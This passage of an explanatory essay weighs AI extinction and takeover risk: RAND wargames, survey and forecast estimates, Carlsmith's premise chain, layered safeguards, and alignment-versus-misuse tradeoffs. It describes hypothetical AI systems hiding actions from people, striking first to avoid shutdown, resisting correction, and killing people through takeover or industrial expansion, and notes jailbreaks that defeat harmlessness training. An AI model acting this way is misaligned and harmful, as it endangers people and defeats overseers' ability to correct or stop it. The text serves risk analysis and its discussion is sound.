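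Pathogens came closer to being able to kill everyone. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. But an AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out, according to a passage reproduced in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

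The third method was the most dangerous. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear how much AI would help anyone do it.

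According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to keep its actions hidden for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

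The results are less reassuring than the study's starting hypothesis. One of the three methods looks physically sufficient to cause extinction, another might be, and an attacker could combine them. The RAND report points out that a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors had gathered. The study's most convincing finding is that none of the three methods would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to cause it.

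### Nuclear winter and its survivors

RAND's conclusion about nuclear war depends partly on how the war would affect the climate, which scientists have debated since the 1980s. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire. Rain and other processes soon remove smoke from the lower atmosphere, but the most intense fires could push soot into the stratosphere, where it would stay for years. In this scenario, called nuclear winter, the soot would block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war.

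ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect the resulting fires to produce and spread less soot, with milder effects. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

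Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories usually predict a severe nuclear winter, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons usually predict a milder one. Ross points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that a severe nuclear winter would undermine, since even a successful first strike could starve the country that launched it. This is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it doesn't refute their models.

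The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. It proposes four scenarios for future research, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, but the committee ran no models of its own and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee concluded that uncertainties build up at every step and rule out precise predictions. For example, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, how much of that becomes soot and how much of the soot rises that high. If estimates of these four quantities could each be off by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

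The dispute matters less for the question of extinction than it first appears, because even five billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Ross quotes research suggesting that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. People survived that ice age, although there were far fewer of them and they did not depend on farms.

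It is harder to say whether survivors would rebuild. They would have some advantages over the first farmers, including domesticated crops, books and plenty of scrap metal. But people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil. Survivors would also need to avoid a second disaster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. At that rate, even a 10,000-year recovery would carry only about a 1% risk of natural extinction.

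That figure may be too optimistic for survivors of a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how fragile modern civilisation is, whereas our ancestors already knew how to live without electricity or supermarkets. The RAND team also warned that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Extinction after a nuclear war therefore seems more likely to come from several disasters in a row than from the war alone, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

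### No deadline after losing control

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies and publicises such risks, argues that RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI might gain control by killing similarly few people, and could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

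If this is right, most of RAND's obstacles disappear once people have lost control. An AI that nobody could stop wouldn't need to hide a chemical plant. It could wait until robots were able to do all its maintenance, and it could spend decades looking for isolated communities.

A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing, so the Observatory was changing the question and should at least describe a method that would work. The Observatory answered that people with total control over a population have committed genocide with very simple weapons. This answers the objection about methods, but it assumes that the AI already has total control. The Dutch also expected to survive their surrender. People would have much less reason to surrender to an AI they thought intended to kill them all, though the AI might be able to hide its intentions.

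A small yearly risk can become very large if it continues indefinitely. Suppose an AI in permanent control had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity. The chance of extinction would be about 26% after 300 years and over 99% after 5,000. But these figures hold only if the risk stays the same every year. If the AI settled on its goals early and those goals included keeping people alive, later centuries might add hardly any risk.

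### Why an AI might kill people

Even an AI that did not aim to harm anyone might kill people as a side effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that those who expect extinction think an AI that nobody can correct would eventually divert resources away from human use. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. Similarly, an AI trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cover the land with computers and power plants until people could no longer grow food.

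This argument doesn't depend on RAND's first requirement, the goal of causing extinction. People have wiped out many species by destroying their habitats, usually without wanting them gone. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional is reasonable while people can still notice and resist, but less so once they no longer can.

An AI might also kill people because they are rivals. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would be foolish to leave behind clever antagonists who might build another AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how fear could make this worse. People might want to shut an AI down before it became too strong to stop, and the AI might expect them to try. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, as in Fearon's example of two gunslingers.

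Which of these motives matters most depends on how strong the AI is. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that a weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to win otherwise. A much stronger AI would have little to fear from people, so the greater danger would come later, from its industrial activity. An AI that still needed human allies would also have a reason to hold back from killing people.

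### Why it might spare them

One argument that an AI might show restraint comes from economics. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is stronger than people, wants what they have and doesn't care about them. If people can flee, taking everything leaves the AI less to take later. If they can't flee, the AI still takes only part of what they produce. People can also threaten to produce just enough to survive, which may force a patient AI to pay them in advance.

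Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make goods worth 100 a year when they can keep most of them, but only the 20 they need to live on when they can't. An AI that takes everything gets 100 once, and after that there is nothing left to take except what keeps its workers alive. If it takes 40 a year instead, it can continue indefinitely and gets more in the long run.

This argument holds only if people can make something the AI can't make more cheaply. If robots could use the same land to produce goods worth 1,000, the AI would lose 960 a year by leaving people on it. Trade could therefore protect people while AI still depended on human work, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligence with its own factories.

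The Redwood Research post argues instead that an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. Doing so would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. The AI might lose less than a billionth of everything it could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people could be enough for it to spare them. The post puts the chance that an AI would have at least that much concern at perhaps 85%.

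If Amodei is right that models absorb humanlike motivations from human writing during training, a misaligned AI could still have some sympathy for people. The post also suggests that other civilisations might reward the AI for sparing us, either through ordinary trade with aliens it met or through "acausal" trade, in which parties who never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. The prospect of such rewards is far more speculative than sympathy absorbed in training.

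A slight concern for people might not be enough for an AI to spare them, though. One commenter on the post imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would count as a loss of 8 billion, so the AI would give up our solar system to avoid that. But a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars would be worth 100 trillion to this AI, or 12,500 times as much as all human lives. It would spare people only if one galaxy more or less hardly mattered to it.

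Impatience could have a similar effect. If an AI valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would reduce the value of what it gained by almost 1%, which is millions of times more than a billionth. AIs competing to expand might also be unable to wait, because a rival could get ahead.

The commenter gave no more than a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little, arguing that developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. An AI might also care about something that only resembles people, such as simulations that constantly praise it. This objection is serious if developers have to instil concern precisely, but less serious if models pick it up from human writing without anyone planning it.

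The post guesses that if an AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. It attributes more than half of that extinction risk to industrial expansion. The post calls itself "low-effort notes", and its numbers are useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks an AI almost certainly wouldn't care about people at all should expect extinction to be much more likely.

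Even if people survived, the ways of keeping them alive that use the fewest resources might be to house them in shelters while industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere, or to copy their minds into computers. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction.

### What each pathway could do

When Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) named misuse and loss of control as the two routes that generally worry experts. Loss of control is the more plausible route to literal extinction, because it could leave behind an AI able to kill any survivors.

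Misalignment could therefore cause extinction by itself. This would require an AI that could take over and keep running without people, and that either wanted them dead or didn't care enough to leave them what they need to survive. Extinction could also follow a gradual loss of control, as in Critch and Russell's scenario of automated companies that use up people's farmland and water. A takeover could also leave people alive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still count it as a catastrophe if people lose control over their future or can no longer lead flourishing lives.

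Terrorists and cults would find extinction much harder to cause. A small group that released a pathogen would have no way to reach isolated communities, and the attack might well kill its own members. Few groups want everyone dead. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members, and Vermeer thinks about that many people could revive the species. Collapse is the more plausible worst case. A pathogen that spread before causing symptoms could infect most of humanity, or several outbreaks at once could cut off food, water and power.

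Mirror bacteria might be an exception. They don't exist yet, but they would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards making them, because they could probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Since they might spread through the environment on their own, isolation could offer much less protection than against an ordinary disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless considers engineered pathogens more plausible as one of several causes of extinction than as the only one.

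Anyone who used AI to seize power would usually want people to rule, so permanent subjection is more likely than extinction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. Extinction would require either a ruler who wanted it or an AI that escaped the ruler's control. In the second case, misuse would have caused extinction through misalignment.

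Great-power conflict is the pathway most likely to kill billions without killing everyone. A nuclear war could destroy civilisation in many countries, and perhaps everywhere for a time. It would probably cause extinction only if combined with something else, such as engineered pathogens released during the war or another disaster that struck the survivors. Governments that feared defeat might also hand power to AI systems they didn't understand. But a war that destroyed chip factories and data centres could delay superintelligence by many years, so the effect of war on the total risk of extinction is unclear.

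### Is extinction far worse than losing 99%?

A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would kill 7.92 billion. One that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only the deaths count, the two are almost equally bad.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could have descendants for as long as the Earth remains habitable. If humanity would otherwise last another million years with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, often use this argument to prioritize extinction over other risks.

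Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would have a good future. If they would probably never rebuild, or would live permanently under a cruel ruler, their survival would add much less value. This is why many longtermists worry about every existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

Others reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, so preventing future lives harms nobody. They can still think extinction would be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive and end projects that people hoped others would continue. But they don't have to think it would be thousands of times worse than a war that kills nearly everyone.

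ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes objections that don't depend on whether future people count. Some critics argue that talk of humanity's survival distracts from disasters already harming people, especially marginalised and indigenous groups. Others worry that leaders could use such high stakes to justify authoritarian rule or pre-emptive military action. A government convinced that a rival's AI would kill everyone might risk even nuclear war to stop it.

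## How likely is each pathway?

How much effort preventing extinction deserves depends on how likely extinction is as well as how bad it would be. People estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in three main ways: they ask experts or forecasters for a number, break a scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities, or count how often similar events have happened.

Counting past events works best for great-power conflict because there is a long record of wars, though a forecaster still has to guess how much AI changes the historical rate. It works only partly for misuse, because cyberattacks are common enough to give a usable rate, but biological attacks are rare and nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup. There are no past events to count for misalignment. Forecasters can multiply the probabilities of successive steps for any pathway, but they have mostly done this for misalignment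 because that argument is already a chain of premises. Surveys can cover every pathway, so most published estimates come from them.

### The newest surveys

The most recent estimates of a very large AI catastrophe come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

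| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI agents can already finish a day's software work and prove major theorems, which makes them look like more than just capable assistants. The lower row therefore now seems the better guide, although robots still lag well behind.

The panel did not divide these figures between pathways. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as separate.

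Panel members were more specific about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation ranked lower. This ranking doesn't apply to larger catastrophes, because a power grid failure could easily kill 50 people but is much less likely to kill 800 million.

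*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the pathways. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misalignment and 17% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states. Assuming "pragmatic" safety measures, they gave lower estimates of 12%, 9% and 7%.

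These figures don't establish that misuse is the biggest danger. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group produced each figure. The uncertainty ranges for weapons (15% to 28%) and competition (12% to 22%) overlap. Competition also causes other risks, and it isn't the same as war.

The figures are far higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, mainly because the threshold for a catastrophe was far lower. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or a worldwide collapse of democracy would each have counted. The financial threshold is only about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

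Surveys of AI researchers are less up to date on this question. The best-known one that asked for a probability is AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described those results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that result doesn't give a probability.

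The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers and worded its questions in several ways. In one version, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates. The question had no deadline and did not distinguish misalignment from misuse.

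Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. Among 59 people at a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. People often attend such events because they are worried about AI.

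Researchers can also appear much less concerned when a survey asks a different question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not their main answer. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since someone who sees a 5% chance of a future disaster may still worry more about fraud or surveillance now.

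### AI, pathogens and nuclear war on one scale

None of these surveys gives an extinction probability for each pathway. Two older sources come closest. One is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Two years later, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. They estimated catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, separately from extinction. These are the medians for 2100, with experts answering on their own subjects:

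| Hazard | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

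Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. AI ranks higher for extinction because so few nuclear wars would kill everyone. To illustrate with invented figures, if war has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and 1% of those catastrophes end in extinction, its extinction risk is 0.1%. If misalignment has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and 50% of those end in extinction, its extinction risk is 1.5%, or 15 times as high.

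Only a large change in beliefs would undo this reversal. War would be as great an extinction risk as misalignment only if 15% of catastrophic wars killed everyone, which is hard to believe because many people would probably survive even a nuclear winter. Even if the share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction were halved, misalignment would still pose more than seven times the extinction risk of war.

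Superforecasters and experts in the tournament disagreed about the size of AI extinction risk by a factor of eight, but both put it at about five times the risk from nuclear war. Ord put AI risk at a hundred times nuclear risk, which may be partly because he was estimating existential catastrophe, a category that includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive. The two groups agreed much less about pathogens. Experts thought a third of pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction, while superforecasters thought fewer than one in a hundred would.

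These hazards only roughly match the three pathways. The nuclear row includes wars that have nothing to do with AI, and the pathogen row could include an attack that someone planned with AI's help. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when organisers told them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Anyone who now expects such AI much sooner has good reason to think the superforecasters' original estimate of 0.38% is too low, even by the forecasters' own reasoning.

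### From near zero to above 90%

Individuals disagree much more than the medians suggest. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (time frame from McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

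At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

People often compare estimates of AI risk that measure different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes some of the best known, and their wording varies widely. Bengio gave a 20% chance in 2023 that AI would turn out "catastrophic", while Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Neither outcome has to mean extinction. Hinton has suggested a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but in April 2024 he put the "existential threat" above 50% without a deadline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm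 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, recently spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, wording that can't be compared with any of the numerical estimates.

The deadline and conditions attached to an estimate make a big difference. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 200 times the yearly rate implied by the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100. MIRI's figure depends on what governments do. Someone who accepted it but saw an even chance of a strong policy that would cut the risk to 10% would put the overall risk at 50%.

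Discussion has done little to bring estimates of AI risk closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group's median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, which suggests that they differ partly over how quickly AI could transform the world.

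### Multiplying along a chain

A number is easier to argue with when its author has broken it into steps. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by giving a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

- 65% that it will be feasible to build capable AI systems that plan and act on their own
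- 80% that there will be strong incentives to build them
- 40% that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do great damage
- 40% that this will end with humanity losing power altogether
- 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. If the two 40% steps were each 70%, the product would be 16%, so moderate disagreements about single steps can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

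The method can also produce a low answer just because someone lists many steps. Ten steps that each seem 80% likely multiply to 11%. That is correct if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people easily forget to assume this, and if the first nine steps had happened, the tenth would probably be very likely. People may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

### Four layers of safety

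Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- a technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, where powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
- oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

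They compare these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The chance that humanity is destroyed is therefore the chance that all four layers fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, that chance is 0.5 to the power of four, or 6.25%.

Other assumptions give very different answers. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets a total risk of 66%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think this much optimism is unreasonable, because every layer faces serious problems. For the total risk to be 5% or lower, even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must believe that, if it does, alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working.

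Multiplying the failure rates of individual layers gives the chance that all of them fail only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there are four layers, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Each layer holds 80% of the time in a careful world and 20% of the time in a careless one, so on average it holds 50% of the time. If the layers were independent, all four would fail about 6% of the time. But because each layer's reliability depends on how careful the world is, the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2 to the power of four and 0.8 to the power of four, or about 21%.

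This is because each failure is evidence that the world is careless. The second layer has only a 32% chance of holding if the first has failed, and the fourth has a 21% chance if the first three have failed. If the layers always failed together, the risk would be 50%.

Some dependence of this kind seems very likely. A race between companies or states makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment and oversight. Dependence can also work in the other direction, if a frightening near-miss persuades governments to strengthen the remaining layers.

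Rapid progress has also weakened the case for relying on a technical plateau. If that layer's chance of holding falls from 50% to 5% and the others stay at 50%, the risk rises from 6.25% to about 12%.

Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so this framework doesn't estimate the risk of extinction alone. It also barely covers war. Even if an AI were aligned with its government and closely overseen, a rival might still launch missiles to stop that government from getting further ahead.

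### Why the risks can't simply be added

With an estimate for each pathway, it is natural to add them up to get the total risk. This counts some disasters twice. For any two events, the chance that at least one happens is:

*P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)*

Adding up the chances for each pathway counts any overlap more than once. Suppose misalignment has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and war has a 10% chance, but both figures include a 1% chance that a misaligned warning system starts a nuclear war. The total is then 12%, not 13%, and the error grows with more pathways and more overlap. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safety measures, which would add up to at least 120%. Treating the risks as independent would give at least 71%, but that would also be a mistake, because the same AI race or the same powerful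 model could cause many of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

Another problem is that medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for total risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. These estimates may still be consistent. If three forecasters each give a 3% chance to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for every hazard is zero, even though all three put the total risk at 3%.

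A forecaster can avoid double counting by dividing possible futures into groups that don't overlap. For example, "war started by misaligned AI" could be a separate group. One disaster can also prevent another. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories in 2035 might rule out an AI takeover in 2040. Estimating each risk separately, as if nothing else goes wrong first, would miss this.

### Should governments use these numbers?

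The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, no accepted theory for calculating the probability, and no way to test whether the people giving estimates are good at this kind of forecasting.

The last problem is especially hard to fix. Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. One forecaster gives the correct odds for each, and another gives each a 1% chance, a hundred times too high. There is about a 99% chance that none happens, in which case the two forecasters will get almost identical scores.

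*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. This is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that depended on slow progress, but it isn't direct evidence of whether powerful AI would be dangerous. More questions will be settled by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes to check then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

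The format of a question can affect people's estimates more than anything they know about the subject. In a 2023 survey by the tournament's organisers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Experts may be less easily swayed, but they aren't immune. The background material for tournament participants listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

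Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a related complaint that, by asking researchers about extinction in this way, the AI Impacts surveys promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts replies that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings.

People who defend using the numbers can accept much of this criticism. Governments have to decide how much to spend on safety, and a government that spends nothing because the probability is unknown is acting as though the risk were close to zero. A rough estimate at least makes the assumption visible. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable in many safety-critical industries.

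A decision may also need much less precision than a forecast. Suppose, in an invented example, that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and a government values preventing each death at $10 million. A safety programme that costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth it if the risk is above 1 in 8,000. Nearly every median estimate in this debate is far higher. But a halt that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and halves the risk is worth it only if the risk is above 2.5%. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 2.1% and would narrowly reject the halt, while the AI experts put it at 12% and would support it.

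This reply is a strong argument for cheap precautions but a much weaker one for drastic measures. If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any policy, so a government should be wary of an argument that would work equally well if the probability were one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the programme or the halt would lower the risk from AI without making a war or a coup more likely.

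## How does work against one risk affect the others?

Work that reduces one AI risk can leave the world in more danger if it increases another, and alignment research may do this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about future AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. Such a system might take over if it has goals that nobody intended, but if it reliably does what its operators want, they might use it to take over.

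The second danger depends on alignment working. Someone who wants to use AI to become a dictator needs it to follow a long plan faithfully, and an AI with unrelated goals of its own would be useless to them and perhaps dangerous. Alignment research could therefore remove one of the main obstacles to becoming a dictator this way.

### Techniques that also help the wrong people

The most common alignment techniques train a model to give the kinds of answers that people, or another AI, prefer. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to everyone, including someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness should make it refuse to help with the attack, but users keep finding prompts that get around this, and a little further training can cheaply undo it. The paper that introduced constitutional AI, one such technique,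 acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen it. The same method can make a model more deceptive or power-seeking. They also worry about corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, because a corrigible AI might accept new goals from a thief or dictator as readily as from its developer.

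Who can abuse a technique depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires a copy of the weights or a service that allows retraining. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which usually only its developer has. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can do all three.

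Research on robustness need not increase misuse. It is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when people try to trick it, so a robust model that refuses to help with a biological weapon will keep refusing. Robustness also doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. However, a robust model with bad goals could be harder to redirect. Another promising approach is AI control, which is meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is deliberately working against its developers.

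An AI could also protect itself from misuse if resisting misuse were one of its firmly held goals. But an AI that defends its goals against criminals might defend them against its developers too, which would be disastrous if the goals were wrong.

### Why the dilemma is a tradeoff

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that aligned AI creates a risk of misuse by definition, because it tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If its goals reflected the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would not ignore any of those people's interests.

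Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over, but not controllable enough to help with a coup. Another might obey a single catastrophic order and still be likely to take over later. An AI that shares its operators' current goals, but doesn't update when those goals change, would be harder to use for a long plot and more likely to end up misaligned.

So how much alignment adds to misuse risk depends on the techniques and on who controls them, rather than on the definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions about this speculative. They examined only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly.

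Reducing one risk can still be worthwhile even if it increases another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse, and the two never happen together. If alignment research cuts the takeover risk to 2% but raises the misuse risk to 4%, the total falls from 11% to 6%. If it instead raises the misuse risk to 10%, the total rises to 12%. Developers can improve these odds by testing what their own staff or a thief could do with a model, as well as what ordinary users could do.

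### Caution and the fear of falling behind

In January 2026 Amodei described several other tensions between AI risks. Building AI carefully takes time, which authoritarian states could use to get ahead of democracies. But if democracies build AI tools to counter autocracies, they could also use those tools against their own citizens, and an overreaction to bioterrorism could produce a surveillance state. He added that governments might have to deal with these problems amid public anger over lost jobs and concentrated wealth.

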